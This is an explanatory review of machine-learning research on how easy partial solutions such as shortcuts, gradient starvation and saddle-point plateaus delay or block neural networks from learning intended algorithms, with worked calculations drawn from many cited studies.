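# Do easy partial solutions delay or block the learning of better algorithms in neural networks?

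## The question and how it can be tested

Neural networks tend to learn the easy parts of a task first. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. It soon learned to get the first digit and the last two digits of the product right. It learned the hundreds digit later, but never the four digits between that one and the first. After 60 passes through the training data, about 81% of its digits were correct, but only about 1% of its answers were completely correct.

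Learning the easy outer digits of a long product may have kept the network from learning the middle ones, or the middle digits may simply be hard, and the network would have failed on them anyway. Trainers should remove the easy digits for a while if they got in the way, but otherwise this would be wasted effort, and the network needs more time or other help. The same question arises whenever a network can learn a partial solution, which is an easy rule that lowers the training loss but gets only some of the task right, or gets it right only on the training data. The intended algorithm is the procedure that solves the whole task and that the trainers want the model to learn.

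### How training picks what to learn

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers (billions of them in a large language model). The loss is one number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the training examples. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. A training step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction. Grosse, in *Lecture 8*, a set of course notes on optimisation, writes the step as

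θ ← θ − α∇E

where θ stands for the weights, E for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, in which each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, typically about a hundred by Grosse's account. The direction is then right on average and noisy every time.

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it first learns whatever lowers the loss soonest, regardless of how much another solution would eventually lower it. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the product depends on only two input digits, so any weight change that links those two to the output lowers the loss at once. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digits and a carry. A network that computes only one of those products still predicts the fourth digit little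 better than chance, so the gradient towards learning that digit is small.

### Four effects, and what would show each

An early partial solution could affect the intended algorithm in four ways.

| Effect | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The model learns the intended algorithm, but later than it would if the partial solution were unavailable | The same model gets there sooner once the partial solution is gone |
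| Blocking | The model does not learn the intended algorithm within any training budget tried, though it can represent it | The model succeeds without the partial solution and fails with it |
| Masking | The model has learned the intended feature internally, but its output follows the partial solution | A simple readout of the model's internal activity recovers the feature, while the output ignores it |
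| Stepping stone | Parts of the partial solution make the intended algorithm easier to learn | The model learns more slowly, or fails, once the partial solution is gone |

The partial solution may also have no effect, in which case the network takes just as long to learn the intended algorithm with or without it.

Whether an easy solution delays a better one or blocks it depends on how long the model is trained and under what settings. Training stops when the computing budget runs out, and as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, whatever has not emerged by then is absent from the final model. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) examines the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With weak decay, the model reaches the easy solution and stays there. With moderate decay, it eventually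 moves on from the easy solution, and with too much, it never fits the data. A finding that the better solution was blocked is therefore specific to the model and settings tested.

Masking is easy to mistake for blocking because the output follows the partial solution in both cases. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found networks whose outputs stayed essentially the same when the experimenters scrambled the harder of two predictive features. The result would be the same whether the network had never learned the harder feature or had learned it but didn't use it. Researchers distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity to see whether it can recover the quantity of interest. Bai and colleagues probed a network that had failed to learn multiplication for the running total that the middle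 digits require. The probe did much worse than on a network that could multiply, which makes masking an unlikely explanation for the failure.

### When "attractor" is the right word

Only some of the early partial solutions that training seems unable to leave are attractors. In the study of systems that change over time, an attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from a wide range of starting points and stays near after a small disturbance.

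A local minimum does meet that condition, at least when training has no noise. The loss there is lower than at every nearby setting of the weights, so after a small change to the weights, the next few training steps bring them back. Grosse calls the set of starting weights that lead to a given minimum its basin of attraction. If a partial solution is at the bottom of such a basin, more training of the same kind won't improve it, though the noise in stochastic gradient descent will sometimes move the weights out of the basin.

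At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with the surface f(x, y) = x² − y², which curves up along x and down along y. Gradient descent from x = 1, y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2 at each step. By the tenth step, x has shrunk to about 0.1 while y is still below 0.01, so the height has fallen from 1 to almost zero and the surface looks flat. It keeps looking flat until about step 30, when y reaches 0.24 and the height begins to fall noticeably. Anyone who stopped at step 20 would have wrongly reported that training had converged. Starting a thousand times closer to the ridge, at y = 0.000001, delays the descent by another 38 steps.

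So a saddle slows training but does not stop it permanently, and a flat region, where the gradient is close to zero over a wide area, has much the same effect. Both are near-stationary points that produce a plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier proofs that training from random weights almost surely does not end at an ordinary saddle, but that plain gradient descent can need exponential time to get past a series of them.

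The standard way to tell a local minimum from a saddle is to measure the curvature of the loss in every direction. At a local minimum, the loss curves upward in all of them, while at a saddle it curves upward in some and downward in others. Dive into Deep Learning argues that saddles are likely to be more common because a network has so many directions. Bai and colleagues describe their network, which stalled while learning to multiply, as stuck in a local optimum. But they observed a loss that stayed flat, in both the small network and a larger one, and a saddle that training escapes slowly would produce the same curve.

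Noise muddies the distinction, and in a surprising direction. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied sets of weights that training cannot leave once it is inside them, such as all the settings in which two hidden units are identical and the network acts like a smaller one. They call such a set stochastically attractive if, for any distance and any probability you name, training that starts close enough to the set has at most that probability of ever straying beyond that distance. Near these sets the noise shrinks along with the distance, and noise of that sort pulls inwards. Imagine a quantity that at each step either grows by half or falls by 40%, with even odds. Its average rises by 5% a step, yet one rise and one fall together multiply it by 0.9, so almost every individual run dwindles towards zero. In one dimension Chen and colleagues' condition for attraction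 is

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L is the loss, D measures the strength of the noise, and the two dashes denote curvature at the set. The first term can be negative if the second is large enough. A saddle, or even a local maximum of the loss, can then hold training in place, and a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes that more likely.

### Why the order of learning proves little

If a model learns the easy part of a task, stalls, and later learns the hard part, that sequence alone doesn't show that learning the easy part delayed the hard part. The hard part may take that long to learn anyway.

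*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows how a network can learn patterns in sequence simply because it learns some faster than others. In a two-layer linear network with tiny starting weights, the weights grow exponentially along several directions at once, each at a rate s equal to the strength of one pattern of correlation between inputs and targets. A direction that starts at size ε takes roughly ln(1/ε)/s to reach full size, so a pattern twice as strong takes about half the time. While the weights are still small, the patterns don't affect each other's growth rates, so a weak pattern would grow no faster if a stronger one were absent.

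Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a rival explanation for the delay in a tiny transformer. The network had to read a list of numbers and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It learned to copy the first number early, but the other outputs stayed wrong through a plateau. During this plateau, the attention pattern, which determines the inputs that each output draws on, was already moving towards the correct one. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by ten from the start, the network converged sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, convergence took much longer. The easy copy was available in all of these runs, so the length of the plateau depended a lot on how quickly the attention pattern formed. These interventions don't show whether the copying also slowed that process.

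There are other possible explanations. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be the frequent ones. For multiplication, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to the way the computation is laid out. If this is right, the easy digits have little to do with the failure.

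### Removal experiments

The direct test is to train the same model with and without access to the partial solution and compare how long it takes to learn the intended algorithm. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on small transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the odds for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The intended algorithm predicts the next symbol from what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. A simpler rule uses only how often each symbol has appeared and ignores the order. The networks learned the simpler rule first, stopped improving for a while, and then switched to the intended algorithm.

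Edelman and colleagues asked whether counting helped the networks learn or was "just a by-product". They trained other networks on chains where the counts carry no information about what comes next, and tested them on the original chains. These networks learned much faster and skipped the long plateau. The researchers also tried distributions in between, and learning sped up when the counts carried little signal. These results suggest that the simpler solution delays the better one, though Edelman and colleagues write only that it "may delay" it.

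The hedge is fair, because removing the easy rule also changed the data. With two symbols, one of the sizes tested, an ordinary chain is described by two numbers, the probabilities of leaving each symbol. Counting is useless only if both symbols are equally common in the long run, which requires those probabilities to be equal, so one number describes the whole chain. The networks that learned faster therefore had more regular training examples as well as no easy rule to distract them. Testing them on the original chains makes it unlikely that they had learned a narrower trick, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from removing the easy rule and how much from the regularity.

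Removing easy examples can also make a task harder. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that if the training data contain no short examples, the model's behaviour stays close to where it began for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A short example isn't a partial solution, since solving it may require the intended algorithm on a smaller scale. An experimenter who deletes easy examples to get rid of an easy rule could therefore also delete examples that help teach the intended algorithm, and then mistake the slowdown for evidence that the easy rule had been helping the model learn it.

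Changing the objective instead of the data has its own side effects. If trainers stop scoring the outer digits of a product, the network also loses any practice those digits gave it in multiplying single digits. The best protection is to remove the partial solution in more than one way, and to add a control run that alters the data about as much but leaves the partial solution in place. Giving the model extra help tests something different. Bai and colleagues eventually got their network to multiply by adding a second training target, the running total, and the network still learned the outer digits first. This shows that the network can represent the intended algorithm and that learning the easy digits early does not necessarily prevent it from learning the rest, but it does not show whether those digits delayed the learning.

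### Where the question comes from

Physicists were describing plateaus in small networks by 1995, as Rawal and DeWeese recount, and in 2000 Fukumizu and Amari traced families of them to redundant hidden units. Edelman and colleagues credit Arpit and colleagues (2017) and Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) with showing that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. This is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions first or to rely on them alone. Several researchers saw this bias as a reason why networks do well on new data, until Shah and colleagues set out its drawbacks in 2020. In the same year Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning", which *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes as exploiting surface regularities instead of the intended structure of the task. In 2022 Power and colleagues described grokking,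 a jump in test accuracy long after the model has fitted its training data. Grokking gives reason to doubt that a model has finished learning when it stops improving. Theory and experiment have given different answers on whether the early solution helps or hinders. Abbe and colleagues (2023) described how simple partial solutions can speed up learning. A year later Edelman and colleagues cited that work but concluded that in their own setting the simple solution was probably a distraction.

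## Theory: how a solved example stops teaching

An easy rule can slow the learning of a better one by getting the training examples right. Most classifiers train on a loss that barely changes once the network answers an example correctly and confidently, so that example produces almost no gradient for anything still unlearned. When one feature loses its learning signal because another already classifies the examples correctly, the effect is called gradient starvation. The starved feature is typically the core feature, the property that determines the right answer. The feature that starves it is a shortcut feature, an easily learned property that goes with the right answer in training but does not determine it.

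### One factor for every weight

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of its output f(x). The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−m))

and gradient descent changes a weight w in proportion to

1/(1 + exp(m)) × ∂m/∂w

The first term is the same for every weight in the network and depends only on how well the network already handles the example, regardless of the method it uses. The second term is how fast the margin would rise if w increased slightly.

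At the start of training, m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised m to 5, the factor is about 0.0067. The gradient from this example to a weight that could help detect the core feature is then about 75 times smaller than it was at the start, even though the core feature is just as informative. With more than two classes, the factor becomes the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves that confidently classified examples lose their gradient in that case too, provided the output does not keep getting more sensitive to the weights.

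The effect of removing a shortcut can be calculated in a linear model with two inputs. Let every example have a shortcut input of 3y and a core input of y, and let both weights start at zero. The shortcut's weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so the core input supplies only a tenth of the margin. The margin m grows at the rate c/(1 + exp(m)), where c is 10 with the shortcut and 1 without it, so it reaches m after a time of (m + exp(m) − 1)/c. For the core weight to reach 1, the margin must reach 10 with the shortcut but only 1 without it, which takes much longer despite the larger c.

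| Core weight reached | Time without the shortcut | Time with the shortcut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 15 | 13 times |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2,200 | 810 times |
| 2 | 8.4 | 49 million | 5.8 million times |

(Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.) The gradient never reaches zero, so this is technically a delay, but by the last row it effectively blocks learning. If the shortcut is absent at test time, any positive weight on the core feature gives the right answer in this noiseless model. But if the shortcut is reversed, it outweighs the core feature nine to one, however long the model has trained.

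### When the shortcut has exceptions

If the shortcut is missing from 5% of the examples, those examples still have a margin of 0 and keep their initial factor of 0.5, while the other 95% have a margin of 5 and a factor of 0.0067. The average factor is 0.95 × 0.0067 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.031, a sixteenth of its starting value. More confidence on the solved examples can lower the average only slightly, because the unsolved ones alone contribute 0.025. With a perfect shortcut, the average can keep falling toward zero, which is why a perfect shortcut comes close to blocking the core feature while an imperfect one only delays it.

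Exceptions where the shortcut points to the wrong class teach even more. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse these in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). In their simplest dataset the core input always equals the label and the shortcut agrees with it in a fraction p of examples. They use the loss exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. Write a for the core feature's contribution to the margin and s for the shortcut's, so that the margin is a + s on ordinary examples and a − s on exceptions. The shortcut stops growing when the exceptions pull it down as hard as the rest pull it up, at

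s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

or 1.47 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. The core contribution then grows at 2√(p(1 − p)) times the speed it would have without the shortcut. For p = 0.95 that is 0.44, so the core feature takes at most 2.3 times as long to reach any given strength. At 99% it takes up to five times as long.

The shortcut's influence fades much more slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of s to a falls as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and falls more slowly when the shortcut is more reliable. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

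All this assumes that only the core feature can solve the exceptions, but a model with enough inputs can memorise them instead. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples had a core input equal to the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. After 50,000 passes, the model classified every training example correctly by using the noise to memorise the exceptions, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹. At losses that small, the pull factor is about equal to the loss, so the average pull on the core feature was hundreds of millions of times weaker than at the start.

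Puli and colleagues explain the result differently. When a linear model can separate the classes, training on the logistic loss moves it towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A large shortcut input needs only a small weight, and memorising a few exceptions adds little to the overall size of the weights. They prove that with few enough exceptions, a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Longer training cannot fix this, because it only moves the model closer to that classifier. They also object that an early bias towards simple features doesn't explain why a network fails to learn better ones later. The two accounts seem largely compatible, since the shrinking factor explains why learning becomes so slow and the max-margin argument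 explains which solution the model is approaching.

### Frequent features and coupled features

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who were interested in how often a feature occurs. In their model, every example of one class contains a common feature and a fraction λ also contains a rare one. Neither occurs in the other class, so either would be enough to identify it. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Shown the rare feature alone, the network then gives the class a probability of at most

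1/(1 + exp(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

If the rare feature occurs in a tenth of the examples and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%. If the feature occurs in one example in a hundred, the bound is 52%, hardly better than chance. The proof is for a network with one hidden layer and assumes that no hidden unit initially responds to both classes.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues then brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They attributed this to brightness being the more frequent feature, but brightness is also much easier to detect than whiskers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't rule out masking, because they measured only the network's output.

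Two years later, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, produced the effect by moving the data slightly. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, with a margin of 0.1. With the shifted data, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser nor several other standard remedies restored the curved boundary.

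Their formal account covers very wide networks, whose output stays roughly linear in the weights throughout training. Imagine a table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight, where each entry is how strongly that weight affects that example's margin. A singular value decomposition splits the table into separate patterns, and these are what Pezeshki and colleagues call features. Each has a strength s, and z measures how strongly the network responds to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

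dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature 1 stronger in the data leaves the finished network responding less to feature 2. They prove that this happens under logistic loss with weight decay when feature 1 is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both. If each example contained only one feature, solving it would take nothing away from the other.

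This theorem describes where training ends, whereas the table of slowdowns above shows how long training takes. A linear model with this loss and weight decay has a single minimum, so the network that underuses feature 2 at the end of training has no better solution to reach. Only a change to the data or the objective would change that solution.

### Penalising confidence

The change that Pezeshki and colleagues propose is called spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on the weights with one on the output:

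log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·f(x)²

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The pull on an example vanishes when 1/(1 + exp(m)) = λm, which for λ = 0.01 means a margin of about 3.4. The target is the same for every example and doesn't depend on how the network handles the others. Strengthening the shortcut further would push solved examples past their target and raise the loss, so the network has to improve the remaining ones some other way.

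Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. Given coloured images with no digits, both networks followed the colour equally often, but the one trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so when a digit was present, its shape could override the colour. However, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test condition, which someone who didn't know about the shortcut could not do.

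They report that spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 40% to 83% on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare. Average accuracy fell by three points. Tuning ordinary training seems to achieve much of the same gain. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay on the same task, ordinary training reached 73% on the worst group and spectral decoupling reached 81%. Spectral decoupling also gained about ten points on two other datasets, one of birds and one of online comments.

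Puli and colleagues think the penalty works because it evens out the margins. The penalty still helps in their linear task, where an assumption behind the starvation theorem fails. They prove that if there are more examples than inputs, only a model that relies solely on the core feature can give every example the same margin. The proof holds only if the shortcut has exceptions. In the two-input model with the table, every example contains the shortcut and the core feature in the same 3:1 proportion, so the margins are already equal and no penalty on the output could change the balance between the two features.

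### Two-layer networks that settle on one feature

Linear models can't represent complicated features, but even a network that can may not use them. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens under some conditions. In the data it considers, a simple threshold on one input separates the classes. Any number of other inputs also carry information about the class, and at least one of them could separate the classes on its own, but only with a more complicated boundary. The inputs are independent of one another within each class. If an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer trains to convergence on the logistic loss, its final output depends only on the simple input.

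They looked for the same pattern in real images by training a small network on 2,048 features extracted by a large, frozen image model. The network reached 93% accuracy on a two-class task. They then built mixed inputs that took a single direction in feature space from one image and everything else from another. The network's answers matched the first image's label 90% of the time and the second's about half the time, which is chance. Yet a new network trained without that direction still classified the images well, so the first network had left a lot of useful information unused.

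Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, track how hidden units grow from very small starting weights. At first the units grow almost independently, and those that line up with a few directions, fixed by the data, outgrow the rest. A wider network has more units but no more of these directions. For data in four clusters that no straight line can separate, they show that late in training, the directions learned first crowd out everything else. This result relies on an assumption about a four-unit network, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

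They concluded that training to a very low loss might make a network harder to fine-tune later. To test this, they trained a larger network on pairs of images, each a handwritten digit and a photograph, where the digit revealed the photograph's class. At intervals they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using new pairs in which the digit did not reveal the class. Accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, against about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone, and fell by eight percentage points between passes 64 and 256 through the training data. When they put no limit on the size of the linear classifier's weights, accuracy no longer fell, but the weights grew about 50 times larger. So late training had mostly shrunk the photograph features relative to the digit features, without erasing them. This supports the hypothesis for a linear classifier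 on frozen features, but fine-tuning the whole network might recover the photograph features more easily.

### How much depends on the loss, the optimiser and the data

Other losses besides the logistic also stop teaching once an example is solved. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a constant gradient with respect to the margin m until m reaches 1, and zero gradient after that. In the two-input model it would freeze the core weight at 0.1 permanently. The gradient of squared error also vanishes when the output equals its target. Pezeshki and colleagues nevertheless suspect that squared error starves features less. There is some support for this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, where a group of unusual examples kept large errors, and so large gradients, throughout training with squared error.

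The optimiser also affects which patterns a network learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions. In two-layer linear networks with squared error, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, while the idealised Muon learns both at the same speed. This would remove the shortcut's head start, but also any benefit of learning simple patterns first.

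Some work uses the name "gradient starvation" for a different effect. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntax dominates the gradient in transformers and so leaves too little of it for learning meaning. It approximates the loss as a quadratic bowl that is much steeper in the syntactic directions. But in a quadratic bowl, progress along one axis doesn't depend on progress along the others, so at a given learning rate the semantic part would be just as slow if the syntactic part were already learned. The steep directions instead limit how high the learning rate can safely go. This is closer to the unequal learning speeds that Zhang, Saxe and Latham described than to one feature using up another's signal.

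*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to measuring this effect by tracking the gradient that reaches each kind of input in networks that combine several. Under a shared loss, the dominant input quickly reduced the error, and the gradient to the weaker, visual input died away. When each input also had its own loss, both gradients stayed strong. The early decay under the shared loss is the more informative result, because an extra loss supplies gradient by design.

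Starvation may not fully explain why networks end up with simple rules. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which optimisers that use no gradients also tended to find simple solutions. One explanation is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search is likely to find one first. If so, changing the loss would do little to prevent it.

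Most of these theorems also hold the dataset fixed. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens as the dataset grows. It treats a trained network as if it had found the shortest description of its data, counting both the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Only the second number grows with the number of examples. If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, it gives the shorter total description beyond 100,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts every example perfectly, the core rule saves nothing, so adding more such examples never makes it the better choice.

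The theory leaves out training time, so it can't predict delay. But when Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, the features the networks relied on changed with the size of the dataset in the order the theory predicted. More data didn't always help. The images also carried small watermarks, which predicted the label very well but came in many patterns that a network had to memorise one by one. The networks used the shape of the digit until the dataset was large enough to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile, and then they switched to the watermarks.

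## Theory: plateaus, traps and stepping stones

Gradient starvation sets in once an easy rule gets the examples right. Training can also stall while an easy rule still makes large errors, if no small change to the weights would reduce them. Theorists can explain how training later starts improving again in some settings, and can prove that it never does in others. On some tasks, the partial solution instead makes the rest much faster to learn.

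### Large errors and almost no gradient

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studied networks that predict the next symbol in a random sequence. In the trigram version of the task, the probability of each next symbol depends on the two symbols before it. These probabilities differ between sequences, so the network has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The intended algorithm finds earlier places where the same two symbols occurred and counts what came next. A bigram predictor does the same with only the latest symbol, and a unigram predictor counts how often each symbol has appeared. These predictors, which use less context than the task needs, are called sub-n-grams.

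The network does the matching in two layers. Each attention head in the first layer copies the symbol from a fixed distance back, so every position holds a record of the symbols just before it. The second layer compares these records with the latest symbols and averages whatever followed the matches. Switching off the head that copies from two places back turns the trigram predictor into a bigram predictor.

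Suppose that *x* and *y* are equally common before the symbol *b*, and that the symbol after *b* is *a* 90% of the time following *x* but 10% of the time following *y*. The bigram predictor gives *a* a probability of 50% in both cases, which is 40 points too low after *x* and 40 points too high after *y*. Only a change that moved the two predictions in opposite directions would help. But no part of the network responds to the earlier symbol yet, so every small change moves both predictions together and the two errors cancel. Copying the earlier symbol and reading that copy in the second layer each have no effect without the other.

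In general, the gradient for a weight θ is the average over sequences of

(predicted odds − true odds) · ∂ log(predicted odds)/∂θ

summed over the possible next symbols. Varre and colleagues prove that at a sub-n-gram solution the second factor depends only on the context that the simpler predictor uses. The errors then average to zero within each such context, and the gradient vanishes.

The sub-n-grams are near-stationary rather than stationary points because the gradient there vanishes completely only in the limit where the sequence length T and the scale c of the attention weights both go to infinity. At finite values, two terms remain. One comes from the inaccuracy of counting in a short sequence. The other is proportional to T√c·exp(−c), which falls about 15,000-fold as c goes from 10 to 20.

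Training can still leave the plateau, because the loss may fall nearby even where the gradient is tiny. If the network copies the earlier symbol slightly and reads the copy slightly, the loss can fall in proportion to the product of the two changes. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape to this kind of curvature or to noise, though they don't analyse how long it takes. In their experiment, with five symbols and sequences of length 32, both first-layer heads first spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both copied the latest symbol. Eventually one of them switched to the symbol before it, and the loss dropped again.

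But a long stay at the bigram stage doesn't prove that the network would have learned faster without it. If the latest symbol alone carried no information about the next one, the network would have to learn both copying heads at once, which might take longer.

### How long a plateau lasts

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes a pattern that many theorists have found in networks with very small starting weights. The weights begin near the saddle point at zero and stay there until they escape along a direction in which the loss falls. The loss then drops quickly, and the network approaches the best solution available with the few components it has activated. If this solution doesn't fit the data, the network is near another saddle and the process repeats. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, a component can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional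 kernel or an attention head, depending on the architecture.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports that in a small transformer, the directions leading away from a saddle dominate the training dynamics after a time of order ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial size of the weights.

In deeper networks, the length of the plateau is much more sensitive to the size of the initial weights. According to the growth formulas of Bantzis and colleagues, the weights of a two-layer network grow exponentially as they leave the first saddle, so cutting their initial size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long. With three layers, the same cut makes it about ten times as long. Bantzis and colleagues also prove that the fastest way out of this saddle uses close to a single component in the deeper layers, and they conjecture that deep ReLU networks go on to visit a series of saddles.

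The early components need not hold up the later ones. In a two-layer linear network, patterns don't affect each other's growth while the weights are small, and in some cases they stay independent throughout training. Saxe and colleagues found the exact solution for such cases in 2014, and Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate it. If a pattern has strength λ in the data, the amount of it that the network has learned by time t is

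θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)·exp(−λt))

where θ₀ is the starting value. Take patterns of strength 3 and 1 that both start at 0.001. By time 4.2 the network has learned 99% of the strong pattern and only 6% of the weak one, which reaches the halfway mark at 6.9. The formula for the weak pattern doesn't contain the strong one at any stage. This independence requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that line up with the patterns.

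The plateaus also depend on how the network arranges its weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of a simplified attention layer. With separate key and query weights, there is a family of stationary points for every subset of patterns the layer could learn, so ten patterns give 1,024 families. Training passes through some of these families as the layer learns the patterns from strongest to weakest. When a single matrix replaces the key and query weights, only two families remain, one where the layer has learned no patterns and one where it has learned all of them, and the loss falls in one sharp drop.

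### Neurons that all turn the same way

A network can also get stuck at a partial solution permanently. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. An output weight then multiplies the result.

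While all the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost nothing, so its errors are simply the targets. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a then changes according to

dw/dt = a·D and da/dt = w·D

where D is the average of target times input, counting only the examples that switch the neuron on. Both rates scale with the neuron's own size, so it turns just as fast however small it is. Growing to a useful size takes a time of order ln(1/λ), where λ now stands for the scale of the starting weights. If λ is small enough, the neurons finish turning before any of them affects the output, and they end up pointing in a few directions set by the data. This is called early alignment.

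The theorem concerns three points in a V shape, for example inputs of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets of 1, 0.1 and 1. Each neuron also receives a constant input of 1, so it can learn an offset. Two neurons are enough to fit the points exactly:

max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x/0.9)

But when D includes all three points, the contributions of the two outer inputs cancel and only the constant remains. Every neuron that has a positive output weight and is on for at least one point turns towards this direction, in which it is on for all three. Such neurons can only add up to a straight line. As they grow, they settle on the least-squares line, which here is flat at 0.7. It is 0.3 too low at the outer points and 0.6 too high in the middle.

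Neurons with negative output weights can't repair this. A ReLU never bends downwards, so its outputs at the two outer points add up to at least twice its output in the middle. A small negative neuron that lowers the middle therefore does at least as much harm at the outer points as good in the middle. A positive neuron that was on at only one outer point would help, but none are left. Adding more neurons doesn't help because they all turn the same way, and the theorem holds even for infinitely many. In an experiment on a similar dataset, the network was still on the line after two million steps.

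The starting weights determine whether the line is an attractor. If every output weight starts strictly larger than the combined size of its neuron's input weights, training ends at a local minimum. If some start equal, training can end at a saddle, where a small change to the weights in the right direction would lower the loss.

The result needs ReLU neurons, a finite dataset, small starting weights and output weights at least as large as the input weights. Without this last condition, some output weights change sign early in training and the network fits the three points. Earlier theorems guarantee that infinitely wide networks reach the best solution if the activation is smooth or the data infinite. Training also failed on a larger dataset that required eight neurons. Boursier and Flammarion found that the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, even though its output weights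 were free to change sign. They think such solutions may still do well on new data because they are simple.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of attention. If the starting weights favour one pattern at least as much as any other, the weights converge to a solution that uses only that pattern. The theorem describes the phase of training that the paper calls competitive.

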